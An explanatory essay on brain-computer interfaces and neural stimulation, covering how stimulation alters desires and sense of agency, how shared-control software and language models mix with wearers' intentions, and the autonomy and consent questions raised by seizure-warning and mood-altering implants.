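Stimulating the brain directly can change what a person wants to do or believes they have done. In 2009 the neuroscientist Michel Desmurget and his colleagues reported on seven patients who were awake during brain tumour surgery. Ed Yong writes in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* that current in the posterior parietal cortex, the region from which Smith's implant recorded, gave them a desire to move. One patient wanted to lick his lips. With a stronger current, he believed he had moved his mouth and talked, and he asked what he had said. Recordings from the patients' muscles showed no movement.

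Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward in the brain, had the opposite effect, making patients move without noticing. One bent his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm. When the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything, he said no.

Patients do not always feel that an urge caused by brain stimulation is their own. Yong contrasts Desmurget's findings with a 1991 experiment in which Itzhak Fried stimulated the supplementary motor area. Fried's patients felt an urge to move that seemed irrepressible and beyond their own will. Desmurget's patients used words such as "desire" and "wanting to" without prompting.

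A patient of the physiologist José Delgado went further and gave reasons for moving. In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), Delgado describes how current deep in the brain made the patient's head and body turn, as if to search for something. When asked why, the patient talked about looking for slippers or having heard a noise. Delgado could not tell whether the patient was inventing reasons for a movement the current had caused, or whether the current had first produced an experience that gave the patient a reason to look around.

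These reports come from a handful of patients, and the stimulation differed from the kind people receive daily for Parkinson's disease. They show that such errors are possible, but not how often a therapeutic implant would cause them.

### What a wearer's answer is worth

A safety test that relied only on asking the wearer would pass some devices the wearer doesn't control and fail some the wearer does. Testers could check how reliable the answers are by including sham trials, in which the device acts independently of the wearer's brain. If the wearer claims the sham movements as often as the genuine ones, as Bertoni's volunteers in effect did, the answers are no evidence of control. A yes is much stronger evidence if the wearer nearly always disowns the sham movements. The result would apply only to that device, with the delays and feedback used in the test.

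To test control directly, testers have to change what the wearer wants and check whether the output changes too. Before each trial, the wearer could draw a card with an instruction to move, move differently or stay still, without the software having access to it. If the output follows the cards, it depends on the wearer. Smith's opt-out trials were similar, except that she made the choice herself. Serino's results suggest that testers who use brain recordings to check what the wearer was attempting should use activity from before the device moved.

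Waiting for wearers to complain would not be enough, because someone who blames a decoder's mistakes on their own poor concentration is unlikely to report a fault. Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020), in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, interviewed nine people who had tried BCIs, two of them with implants. Two of the seven without implants described blaming themselves when the system produced a wrong command, because they assumed they had not concentrated properly. One of them later wondered whether the measurements had been at fault or the computer had needed more time.

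Even the test with cards would not be enough for an implant that could produce wishes, as Desmurget's electrodes did. The implant's output might match the wearer's wishes perfectly, and the wearer might sincerely report wanting every movement, because the current had produced the wishes too. Testers would also need to know what the wearer wanted before the current came on.

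## Who decides when software completes the wearer's movements and words?

Under shared control, the output usually combines the wearer's input with the software's. Unlike the movements discussed so far, which either followed the wearer or did not, it can follow the wearer in one respect and the software in another. How much the wearer controls depends on how designers combine the two inputs.

### Mixing two commands

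For movement, a common method is a weighted sum, which Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, write in essentially this form:

output = (1 − a) × wearer's command + a × software's command

The commands can be speeds, forces or positions, and a is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the output is entirely the wearer's command, and at 1 it is entirely the software's.

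If a wearer pushes a cursor to the right (+1), the software pushes it to the left (−1), and a is 0.7, the output is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, so the cursor goes left. When the two push equally hard in opposite directions, the output is 1 − 2a, and the cursor follows the wearer only if a is below 0.5. At 0.7, the wearer would have to push more than 2.3 times as hard as the software to move the cursor right.

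If this wearer gave up and pushed left too, the output would be −1 instead of −0.4. The wearer therefore controls the cursor's speed but not its direction. A wearer who notices that resisting slows the cursor could correctly conclude that they have some control, but they would still end up at the wrong target.

The weight alone does not determine who is in control, because the software's command may itself depend on the wearer. If the software infers from the wearer's first push that the target is on the right, both commands are +1 and the cursor goes right whatever the value of a. With the same weight of 0.7, a wearer could have a lot of control over the cursor if the software estimates the goal from brain signals, and very little if it estimates the goal from what people usually click.

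In some systems the weight a also changes from moment to moment. Farhadi and colleagues describe designs that raise it when the software's estimate of the goal is more certain, or when a robot comes close to an obstacle. Raising it with certainty works well as long as the estimates that look certain are correct, but when one is wrong, the wearer has the least influence just when they need to correct it.

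Designers can also divide a task between the wearer and the software instead of mixing their commands. The wearer might position a robotic hand while the software sets its angle and grip force.

### An arm that grasps by itself

*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) describes a test of this kind of help by engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, with three healthy volunteers and a man with paralysed legs. All four wore scalp electrodes and had no implants. Scalp electrodes pick up a much weaker and noisier signal than implants do, so the software had more to add.

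The team's preprint, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), describes how the decoder distinguished four mental commands and turned them into movement in two dimensions. To move the cursor left, for example, the paralysed man tried to move his left leg, and to move it down he kept still. A "copilot", a program that estimates the person's goal and helps to reach it, then contributed to the movement.

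In the cursor task, the person had to hold the cursor on the correct one of eight targets arranged in a circle for half a second. The team had used simulated decoder output to train the copilot to drive the cursor towards one of these targets. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the healthy volunteers reached targets 2.1 times as fast with the copilot, and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast.

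The other copilot worked with a robotic arm and used a camera to find four blocks and four crosses on a table. The person steered the arm, and whenever it came within 2.54 centimetres of a block or cross, the arm picked up or put down a block by itself. When the task was to move a single block, the paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 trials without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. The healthy volunteers succeeded in 25 of 80 trials without it and 63 of 80 with it.

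In a longer task he had to move all four blocks to four crosses in a set order, and the review gives his success rate as 93%. He did only seven of these trials, so 93% can't be a share of whole trials and is presumably a share of blocks (26 out of 28). This is three times his success rate with single blocks, although he had the same kind of help. The rules probably explain much of the difference. A single-block trial ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of movement, whereas in the longer task he could pick up a misplaced block and try again.

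The wearer steered the arm while the software decided when it grasped. When the gripper was empty, he could not move the arm over a block without picking it up, except during a five-second pause after each action. In four of the seven long trials, the software had a larger role and picked up a block only if that block also scored best on a formula combining its distance with the direction he was steering. Once the arm took the wrong block, and twice it failed to put a block down on a cross it had reached. Three errors are too few to judge the formula by, but in each case a more elaborate estimate of what he wanted made the arm follow him less well.

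This kind of help needs a short list of possible goals. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a copilot that detects a cup on a table could interpret a command as vague as "move forward" to mean that the person wants a drink, and then handle the grasp. The copilot would not help with free drawing, where there is no such list. A person who wanted to push the cup away would be worse off with the copilot than without it.

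### What a success score leaves out

Suppose software could guess what a wearer wants nine times out of ten from the situation alone. A device that ignored the wearer's brain would then succeed in 90% of trials. The wearer's control would matter only in the other 10%, and an average over all trials could easily hide how the device did in those. A more informative score would count only the trials in which the wearer wanted something the software would not have guessed.

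The robotic arm does fairly well by this standard. The researchers chose the blocks and crosses at random, and the copilot grasped only what the man had steered the arm towards, so the result depended heavily on him. The cursor's gain in speed is harder to interpret, because that copilot also moved the cursor.

Nagarajan (2026) warns in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* that better performance can hide a loss of control. To tell the two apart, Nagarajan proposes keeping the decoded brain signals the same while varying only the assistance, then measuring how often users override it, whether they regard the result as their own, and how well they perform when it is reduced.

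Nagarajan is more concerned about assistance that adapts to its user. A tired wearer may accept suggestions quickly because rejecting them takes effort. If the software treats quick acceptance as success, it will make more suggestions of the same kind, and the wearer will produce sentences faster, but those sentences will become less like what the wearer would have said. Nagarajan calls this neuroadaptive overfitting. The paper proposes the idea and ways to test it, but reports no experiment showing that it happens.

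*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of automation. Thirty healthy people worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, where each had to get a robot to serve them an assigned meal and drink within ten minutes. At the lowest level, they steered the robot with their eyes, looked at an object to select it, and imagined a movement to choose between two actions. At the middle level, they chose a place and the robot found its own way there. At the highest level, they imagined movements to choose the food and drink, and the robot did everything else.

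| Level | Successful attempts | Ran out of time | Average time spent giving commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted teleoperation | 2 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 250 seconds |
| Shared autonomy | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 143 seconds |
| Full automation | 10 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 17 seconds |

An attempt failed if time ran out or if the robot served a wrong item. Full automation never ran out of time, so its five failures, a third of its attempts, must all have happened because someone got food or drink they had not been told to order.

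The cause was probably how people made their choices, more than the automation itself. At the highest level of automation, they used a scalp decoder that identified their choice between two options correctly only about 59% of the time. At the other levels they selected objects by looking at them, which was much more reliable. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that full automation might have done better with eye tracking.

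Most participants still preferred full automation because it was easier. The paper says shared autonomy preserves users' sense of agency, but the evidence for this is weak. Ratings of positive agency differed slightly across the three levels, and none of the differences were reliable. Douglas and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Collier, Narayan and Admoni in which more help from an assistive robot improved people's performance and reduced their feeling of control. Healthy volunteers lose very little when a simulated robot brings the wrong drink, but people who would depend on such a robot every day might put up with more work to get the right drink.

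### "No" or "now"

Software that completes speech contributes a probability for each candidate word, rather than pushing against the wearer as a cursor copilot can. The arithmetic is the same as in the hidden Markov model, with candidate words in place of stages of movement, except that the system also divides each result by the total so the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a wearer is trying to say "no". The brain activity gives 0.6 for "no" and 0.4 for "now", but the language model gives 0.2 for "no" and 0.8 for "now". Multiplying these gives "no" a score of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and "now" a score of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The software chooses "now", which has 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%, of the total score, although the brain activity favored "no".

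A clearer signal could still have produced the right word. In this example, the software chooses "no" once the evidence for it is above 0.8, and at 0.9 it gives "no" a probability of about 69%. But an unexpected word needs stronger evidence than an expected one, so the software helps the wearer least when they say something that people do not usually say.

Designers can reduce this effect by raising the language model's probabilities to a power below one, which brings them closer together. With a power of one quarter, "no" wins with 51%. The power works much like the weight a in the formula for movement. But when it is lowered, the language model corrects fewer decoding errors. People mostly say likely things, so a strong language model usually gets more words right.

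*The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024) reviews the ethical debate. The main defence of language models it reports comes from some researchers who argue that decoding from brain activity alone is still so imperfect that a language model brings people closer to saying what they intend. This is probably right on average, but an average counts every word equally. If the wearer is answering a question about whether to switch off a ventilator, confusing "no" with "now" matters more than getting many plurals right.

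### Whether, what and how

Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control over speech. Executory control is control over whether to speak and what to say. Guidance control is control over how speech unfolds, which lets a speaker steer a sentence while producing it.

A wearer can lose executory control even without a language model. Speech implants record from a part of the motor cortex that is also active when people listen to speech, so a decoder can mistake words the wearer heard for words the wearer was trying to say. The "now" in the example is also a failure of executory control, because the wearer meant to say something else.

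Guidance control matters because people often start a sentence without knowing exactly how it will end. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues describe how a language model could complete such a sentence with something the wearer had not thought of, and the wearer might respond, "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" It would be hard to call this an error, since the wearer had no definite intention for the sentence to contradict, but just as hard to say that the wearer had chosen the words.

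To control a sentence as it is being produced, a wearer would need to hear or see the output almost immediately. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues point out that decoding this fast would probably require more prediction, so giving wearers finer control could also let the software determine more of the sentence.

### When software proposes the whole thing

Wearers of Synchron's implant select options on a screen by imagining that they are moving a foot, which works much like a mouse click. In March 2025 the company announced a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia to build a large AI model trained on brain data. The ethicist Nita Farahany wrote in an essay for CAFE that the companies also demonstrated a version of the brain-computer interface on Apple's Vision Pro headset that let people control their digital environment with brain signals.

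A click can start a complicated action if software has already prepared it. The wearer then has a good deal of executory control, since nothing happens without the click, but can choose only from what is on the screen and has almost no guidance control once the action has started. Zhang, Dossa and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement with 18 healthy people in *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation*. Participants looked at an object through a headset, the system displayed options such as "Place" and "Use", and they chose one by imagining a movement. They used the system for tasks such as having a drink and operating an oven, and on average rated its usability as good.

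Synchron's chief executive, Tom Oxley, told Scientific American that in unpublished work the company detected a brain signal that comes just before a wearer selects the wrong option. Software could use the signal to correct the mistake before the wearer notices it. If the signal is accurate, the wearer has more control over the result because they get what they want more often, but if it isn't, the software will sometimes cancel a choice they meant to make. Oxley asks whether a device will ever act for its users without their consent.

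Bradford Smith, a Neuralink volunteer who has ALS and was the third person to receive the company's implant, uses the chatbot Grok to help him write. He moves a cursor with his brain and selects from Grok's suggestions. When people on X remarked on how polished his answers were, he told MIT Technology Review that he had given Grok some text and asked it to write full answers from it. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said.

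In van Stuijvenberg's terms, Smith controls whether he replies and roughly what he says, while Grok produces much of the wording. He can read a draft before sending it, whereas the speaker in the "no" example could not check the word before it appeared. But a draft can also contain claims nobody had in mind. Farahany imagines Smith describing his medical preferences and the chatbot adding details of a treatment he never mentioned. He would then have to notice the addition and make the effort to remove it.

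Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, describes AI as a "dial" that lets BCI users trade agency for speed. In the terms used here, they mostly trade control, because a person who turns the dial up for a good reason is exercising agency. That applies only if the wearer sets the dial and knows what it does. Angle also asks whether people who hand over some control will feel that the action is not theirs, or will start to feel that they had wanted it all along.

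### Do drafted words change the speaker?

Farahany thinks a chatbot that stands between a person and everyone they talk to would influence what they say and eventually who they are. "What you express, you incorporate into your identity," she told Scientific American.

Experiments on people who write with language models support part of this. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 2,582 people in two experiments to write about contested social issues. Some received suggestions from a program that favoured one side. The views they reported afterwards moved towards that side, and most did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had affected them. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect. The arguments in the suggestions did not fully account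 for the effect, which fits Farahany's idea that expressing a view has an influence beyond that of reading it.

An earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), had similar results. The 1,506 participants wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. People whose writing assistant favoured one answer were more likely to argue for it in their posts, and a survey afterwards found that their opinions had also shifted towards it.

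Both studies used deliberately biased suggestions and measured opinions soon after a short writing task. A change of opinion on one issue is also much smaller than a change in identity. But participants could easily ignore a suggestion by typing something else, whereas Smith has to do more work with the cursor every time he rejects a draft, and he uses the system for most of what he says. These differences are reasons to expect a larger effect in BCI wearers, if it carries over to them, but neither study included any.

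It also matters who supplies the drafts. Farahany points out that two of Elon Musk's companies process Smith's communication, one through the implant and the other through the chatbot. Even if nobody intends to influence him, Smith did not choose the chatbot's usual opinions and phrases and cannot easily inspect them.

### Compared with what?

But Smith cannot speak without help. Before the implant, he depended on an eye tracker that worked only in low light, and he described himself as "stuck in a dark room". He can now communicate faster, and can do so in brighter rooms and outdoors. Farahany herself says that dismissing his messages as not really his would take away the agency he has fought to regain.

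Other ways of communicating involve shared control too. Someone who spells out words by blinking at a letter board needs a partner to read the letters, and the partner may well guess the end of the sentence. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues cite the argument that shared control is what allows speech BCIs to restore communication. T15 gives up some control over individual words to the software that predicts them, but he can take part in conversations that would otherwise end before he finished his first sentence.

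This is a convincing reason to give people such devices, even when the software contributes a lot, but it is much less useful for deciding how much the software should contribute. Once a person has an implant, the alternative to one language model is usually a different model, or the same model with a lower weight, rather than silence. A second design that let the wearer speak almost as fast and override the software more easily would be better for the wearer's agency, even if both designs are far better than nothing.

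Smith has said he would like a more personal model, trained on his past writing, that answers with his own opinions and style. It would probably suit him better than Grok and leave him fewer drafts to correct. But if he changed his mind about something, the model would still predict his old opinion in his own words, and he would be in the position of the wearer trying to say "no".

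## What happens to people's judgement when an implant advises them or changes their mood?

Bradford Smith can read the chatbot's draft and decide whether it matches what he means. Other implants influence the wearer's decisions. Some give information, such as a warning that a seizure is likely, and leave the wearer to decide what to do. Others stimulate parts of the brain involved in mood and motivation, which can change how the wearer decides.

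### A warning before a seizure

The first people to wear an implant that gave advice were fifteen Australians with epilepsy that drugs did not control. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and software learned which patterns tended to come before each person's seizures. When the software detected one, a hand-held device gave a visual or audible warning. The implant did nothing to stop the seizure. The wearer could take medication, move somewhere safe or carry on.

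For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen patients, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control. Patient 1 said he could "push on" with what he wanted to do, such as playing cricket. Patient 6 said the device had been "like an alien at first" but eventually "it became me". She slept better and felt able to bake and bathe safely. Patient 4 ignored the device's warnings.

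Patient 3, by contrast, became depressed, as she had been at times before the trial. She had coped with epilepsy partly by pretending that she didn't have it, and now she had a device that was "always beeping and always red". She felt that she had no control over what she was going to do. No current had entered her brain, so advice alone can affect mood. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that doctors might be justified in refusing such implants to people who already struggle to accept their illness, though that rule would rest largely on her case.

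The interviews show how confident people felt, but not whether they made better decisions. Patient 6 said she made better decisions, but she also said that "nothing could stop me", which Gilbert and colleagues treat as a distorted view of her abilities. How confident a wearer should be depends on how often the implant's forecasts are wrong.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone has a seizure on 10 days out of 100. The device gives a warning on 8 of those days, and also on 18 of the 90 days without a seizure. It stays quiet on the other 74 days, 2 of which bring a seizure. The risk on a quiet day is therefore about 3%, compared with 10% overall. That might be low enough to justify taking a bath, but a seizure is still possible. The risk on a day with a warning is 8 in 26, or about 31%, so most warnings are false alarms. If the light is red nearly every day, as Patient 3 remembered it,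 the wearer learns very little from it on any particular day.

### Coming to depend on the device

In *The Effects of Closed-Loop Brain Implants on Autonomy and Deliberation* (2018), Gilbert's team says an implant's warnings keep patients "in the decisional loop", since patients still choose what to do. The team also sees a risk of what it calls decisional vulnerability, where a patient's heavy reliance on the device weakens their agency.

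Dependence on an implant matters most when the device is removed. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) report in *How I became myself after merging with a computer* that Patient 6 described lasting distress after surgeons removed her implant, and felt that she had lost abilities it had given her. She still had epilepsy, so some of this was presumably the loss of a useful warning of seizures. But she had also come to think of the device as part of who she was.

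Frederic Gilbert, the philosopher who led the interviews, has since studied a paralysed person with a movement BCI. In his conference talk *The Psychological Impacts of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces on Human Agency and Autonomy*, Gilbert (2025) describes a state he calls "being-of-the-loop", in which the wearer comes to experience the BCI as part of the self rather than as a tool. The wearer felt freer and more capable, but Gilbert also reports overreliance, "borderline addiction" and a risk of distress if the device is suddenly disconnected.

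Gilbert's slides quote the wearer, who found that the BCI's movements felt more natural the more they used it. Sometimes, however, the decoder mistakenly produced a movement without a command, and the wearer would doubt their own mind, wondering, "Did I think that?" The wearer expected losing the implant to be much like the trauma of the original spinal injury.

That was one person's prediction. "Addiction" may also be the wrong word, because people who would be distraught to lose a wheelchair are not addicted to it. Interviews have another weakness. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2026) points out that a patient may use "autonomy" to mean independence when the interviewer means self-determination. Being able to take a bath alone shows independence, but it does not show that the person weighs the risk of the bath well.

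### Current that changes a mood

In a 1999 report that Gilbert quotes in part, Bejjani and colleagues described a woman with Parkinson's disease who became depressed when doctors stimulated her brain through one particular contact. She began to cry and said she no longer wished to live. When the doctors asked why, she said that everything was useless and she was worthless. The depression disappeared less than 90 seconds after they switched the current off. For the next five minutes she laughed, joked and playfully pulled the examiner's tie, and she later remembered the whole episode.

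While the current was on, she despaired about her life and could explain it. If a doctor had asked her then whether to continue treatment, she would probably have understood the question, but she might have given an answer she would have rejected two minutes later. Someone who receives a seizure warning can learn how far to trust it by comparing it with what happens next, but this woman had nothing to compare her mood with until it lifted.

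Her case was easy to recognise because the change was abrupt. If her mood had worsened over several weeks, she and her doctors could have blamed her illness or her circumstances.

### How common are changes of personality?

People with deep brain stimulation (DBS) implants have reported feeling alienated, more impulsive, less lively or "like a robot", according to *Losing Meaning*, a philosophical paper on how such treatments affect a person's life story. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether stimulation is the cause. Gilbert himself is among the doubters, and co-wrote the 2018 paper *Deflating the 'DBS Causes Personality Changes' Bubble*.

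Studies that follow ordinary patients have found less dramatic effects. *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation and Self-Perception in Clinical Treatment of Refractory Epilepsy* (2021) followed 12 people with responsive stimulators, and their family caregivers, for two years. Neither the patients nor their families thought the implant had changed the patient's personality. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* draws on interviews with six patients and five caregivers before surgery and nine months after stimulation began. The patients who benefited felt reconnected with the person they had been before their illness, though still far from the person they wanted to be. Their relationships generally improved, but the adjustment also caused problems.

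Both studies are small, and a stimulator that interrupts seizures is not meant to affect mood. The studies are also consistent with the alarming reports, because a single case can show that stimulation can change someone, but not how often this happens.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a change. The 2025 review *Deep Brain Stimulation* notes that psychologists have no agreed definition of personality. A woman who becomes sociable after ten years of depression has changed a great deal since the day before surgery. She may still say she is herself again, because she is comparing herself with who she was before the depression.

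In *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency* (2021), Schönau, Dasgupta and colleagues offer more specific questions. They divide the experience of agency into four dimensions and connect each with an ability people need.

| Dimension | What the wearer needs to be able to do | Example of a question for the wearer |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Control an intended action | Did you feel responsible for what the device did? |
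| Privacy | Negotiate other people's access to their body, information and decisions | Did the device reveal more than you wanted? |
| Authenticity | Connect their past, present and future selves | Can you still make sense of yourself over time? |
| Trust | Rely on their own senses and judgement | Could you trust the feedback from the device? |

The main claim is that a problem in one dimension tends to spread to the others. In one invented case, a man with ALS called Armando is tempted to tell a visiting friend to leave and decides not to, but his speech implant has already said it aloud. The device has exposed a private thought. Armando also doesn't know whether to blame himself for his friend's hurt feelings, and he may become wary of what he lets himself think.

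In another case, Cora has a closed-loop stimulator for severe depression. At a funeral, the device detects a certain pattern of brain activity and increases the current, so she does not feel sad. She might attribute this to the device or conclude that she never cared much for the person who died. If she can't tell where her feelings come from, she may form a false view of her own past.

Schönau and colleagues point out that wearers can be wrong about any of these dimensions, not only about control. Someone may become more impulsive without noticing, even though the change is obvious to their family.

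### Closed-loop stimulation for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder

Cora is fictional, but devices like hers exist. In 2021 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reported on Sarah, a 36-year-old woman who had been depressed since childhood. They found a fast rhythm in her amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, that indicated how severe her symptoms were. Whenever her implant detected this rhythm, it stimulated a different region, according to *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (2026). Each burst lasted six seconds.

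The Swaddle's *Brain Implant Offers Hope For Treatment‑Resistant Depression* reported that Sarah's old thoughts still came up, "but it's just…poof…the cycle stops", as she put it. She also said that the device added to what she had learned in therapy. By her account, the current kept the thoughts from taking over without removing them. This may have left her better able to judge them, which would be a gain in autonomy, but the evidence is one patient's description.

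Results from a single patient are especially hard to interpret because stimulation for depression has disappointed before. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* (2026) recounts that several early studies of conventional stimulation looked promising, but two later, larger trials ended early because active stimulation did no better than the control condition. In one trial that researchers stopped midway, 20% of patients responded to active stimulation and 17% to a sham, according to slides from UCSF. More recently, in *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers predict therapeutic outcomes* (2025), half of 26 patients responded and 35% reached remission, but the patients knew they were receiving stimulation during that phase.

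There is even less evidence for closed-loop systems. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* (2025) found only five studies of them in psychiatry, none with more than five participants. Two concerned obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which intrusive thoughts drive people to repeat certain acts, and one depression. To find a signal for OCD, one team recorded brain activity while patients logged their symptoms at home and during therapy sessions that deliberately provoked those symptoms. Another trial is mapping the brain circuits involved in OCD, according to *Next-Generation Neuromodulation for Anxiety* (2026).

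In November 2026 a team at Zhejiang University announced that all six patients in a trial of its closed-loop system for depression had responded and five had reached remission. The effects appeared within one to eight weeks. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) adds that the trial had no control group, that the team has not published a paper, and that the team's leader founded the company developing the device.

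An ongoing American trial could provide better evidence. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (2025) describes its final stage, in which patients go through three conditions in random order without knowing which is which. In one, the current responds to the patient's brain signal, and in another it comes in bursts on a fixed schedule. If patients do equally well in both, responding to the signal has no added benefit.

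Even a system that works well would raise a question about judgement. Goering, Klein and colleagues, in *Staying in the Loop* (2017), worry that self-adjusting psychiatric stimulators may take the person "out of the loop" in areas where people expect to have conscious control. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026) reports that, in the trial with 26 patients, a slow rhythm near one of the electrodes tracked momentary anxiety as well as depression, and researchers are considering such signals as triggers for closed-loop stimulation. But anxiety can be a symptom or a sensible response to real danger, and the strength of one rhythm may not show which it is.

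### The TRICK test

In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas ask how an implant might reduce a person's autonomy even though that person freely agreed to it. TRICK stands for transparency, rationality, irresistibility and consent kinetics. The first three come from the debate about nudges, which are small changes in how options are presented, such as putting the salad where diners will see it first.

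The test case is a hypothetical implant that predicts Maria's seizures and prevents them with pulses of current. An app tells her about each intervention and lets her easily veto it. She has fewer seizures, and her anxiety no longer distorts her judgement. The implant therefore meets the criteria of transparency, rationality and resistibility.

Kiener and Douglas compare Maria with a real patient and quote him as saying that he could "push on or off". In the 2017 paper by Gilbert and colleagues, this patient, Patient 1, says only that he could "push on", meaning carry on. His implant gave warnings and delivered no treatment that he could switch off, so his experience can't show what a veto over stimulation would be like.

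Maya, a scientist, has the same implant as Maria. Knowing that a seizure is coming makes her so anxious that the warning is nearly as disabling as the seizure. After long discussions with her doctors, she chooses a "stealth mode" in which the implant prevents seizures without telling her. Kiener and Douglas think this can increase her autonomy. They distinguish type transparency (knowing what the implant does in general) from token transparency (knowing about each time it acts). They would put type transparency first and add token transparency only when it helps the particular patient. Doctors could also withhold some operational details for a while, as long as they eventually disclosed them.

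Patient 3's distress supports this view, since frequent alerts harmed her. In stealth mode, though, if Maya feels strange one afternoon, she won't know whether the implant has just acted. A log she could open later would reduce this problem without bringing back the warnings.

Another of their cases is a weaker argument against transparency. Daniel finds a setting that makes him deeply calm and keeps turning it up until the pursuit of calm dominates his life. The harm comes from his being able to turn it up, and telling him less about the setting would not necessarily stop him.

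Robert's case concerns rationality. He has bipolar disorder and an implant that steadies extreme emotions. He is offered a stressful job in a city far from his family, friends and therapist. Each time he starts to feel anxious about it, the implant calms him. He can still list the risks, but they no longer bother him, so he takes the job and his health suffers.

The implant would have failed him in the same way if the job had been worse, because greater danger would have made him more anxious and the implant would have responded with more current. Closed-loop stimulation is already in trials for bipolar depression, as UCSF's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression* describes, but that treatment aims to relieve depression, not suppress worry about a job offer.

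Muted emotions do not always reduce autonomy. Kiener and Douglas contrast Robert with Taylor, who uses the same kind of implant to temporarily suppress painful emotions after a trauma. Taylor also loses some ability to feel what his choices mean to him, but the relief lets him take part in therapy and recover. They compare this to a climber who has to step down to find a better way up. Taylor chose the muting for a limited purpose, whereas nobody had set Robert's implant to leave his anxiety alone while he made an important decision.

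### An urge that is hard to resist

Alex is a student whose implant responds to the threat of a seizure by stimulating his brain, rather than by sending him a message. He feels a strong urge to rest or leave a noisy room, and finds it hard to resist. Kiener and Douglas argue that the implant can still increase his autonomy, because he values his health and seizures disrupt his plans. When a weaker influence would not get him to stop working, he loses an hour of study but avoids a seizure that would have made him lose much more. They compare the implant to a guardrail that keeps him on a road he has chosen.

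Kiener and Douglas also reply to two philosophical objections to manipulation. Robert Noggle objects to influences that make something seem more important than it is, and Luc Bovens objects when what moves people to act is not what would justify the act. Alex's urges come when he has good reason to rest, so they think these objections have little force in his case. They concede that he hands some control of his actions to a device.

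The argument works only if the urges come at the right times. In the made-up example of the warning device, 18 out of 26 alarms were false. A wearer can ignore a false warning, but with the same error rate, Alex would stop work needlessly 18 times out of 26. If the tiredness felt ordinary, he might also conclude that he wasn't cut out for studying.

It also assumes that Alex wants the same thing every time. Suppose that the night before an exam, he knows the risk and decides that finishing his revision matters more to him than avoiding a seizure. The implant detects the usual pattern and makes him tired anyway. He has very little control over whether he rests, because the urge to rest does not depend on what he has decided. A driver can see a guardrail and rarely has a reason to drive through it, whereas Alex might have a good reason to keep working.

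A better comparison is someone who gives a friend their car keys before a party. If the friend later refuses to hand them back, the friend is respecting a decision the owner made while sober, and the refusal lasts only until the morning. Alex's implant could be like this if he had agreed to these particular urges, knew how often they would be mistaken and could suspend them in advance for an evening. Under those conditions, Kiener and Douglas are right that an influence can be hard to resist and still serve autonomy. Otherwise, the implant protects Alex's health, which is only one of the things he cares about.

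### Consent from a changed mind

The arrangement with the car keys also works because the owner wants much the same things the next morning as before the party. But an implant that acts on mood may change what its wearer wants. Kiener and Douglas use the term consent kinetics for the forces that act on a person's consent after they first give it, including the effects of the implant itself.

One hypothetical case is Victor, a pianist with bipolar disorder whose implant controls the illness but unexpectedly removes his passion for music. In one version, the implant later makes his hands clumsy. Other treatments would spare his playing, but he no longer cares about it and agrees to keep using the implant. In another version, he stops taking a drug for a hand tremor because playing well no longer matters to him. In both versions he understands the facts and would pass the usual tests of whether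 a patient can make medical decisions.

Kiener and Douglas think it would be reckless for Victor's doctors simply to accept either decision, because the implant may have produced the indifference behind it. Doctors usually examine consent to a treatment more closely than a refusal, but Kiener and Douglas see no moral difference between the two in this case. They recommend several conversations over time, or weakening or pausing the implant while Victor decides. Alternatively, he could give what they call meta-consent by saying before the operation how he wants doctors to handle his later consent. They accept that doctors may ultimately be unable to treat him against his will.

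Pausing the implant can itself affect the wearer's mood. When doctors switched off the current that had made Bejjani's patient despair, she was mildly elated for five minutes before her usual mood returned. In Victor's case, a longer pause might bring back his bipolar disorder, which also distorts judgement. No setting is guaranteed to reveal what he really wants. His doctors could ask him at both the normal and a reduced setting, and if he gave the same answer each time, they would have much better grounds for accepting it. If the answers differed, his earlier instructions would help, but he gave those before he knew what life was like with the illness under control.

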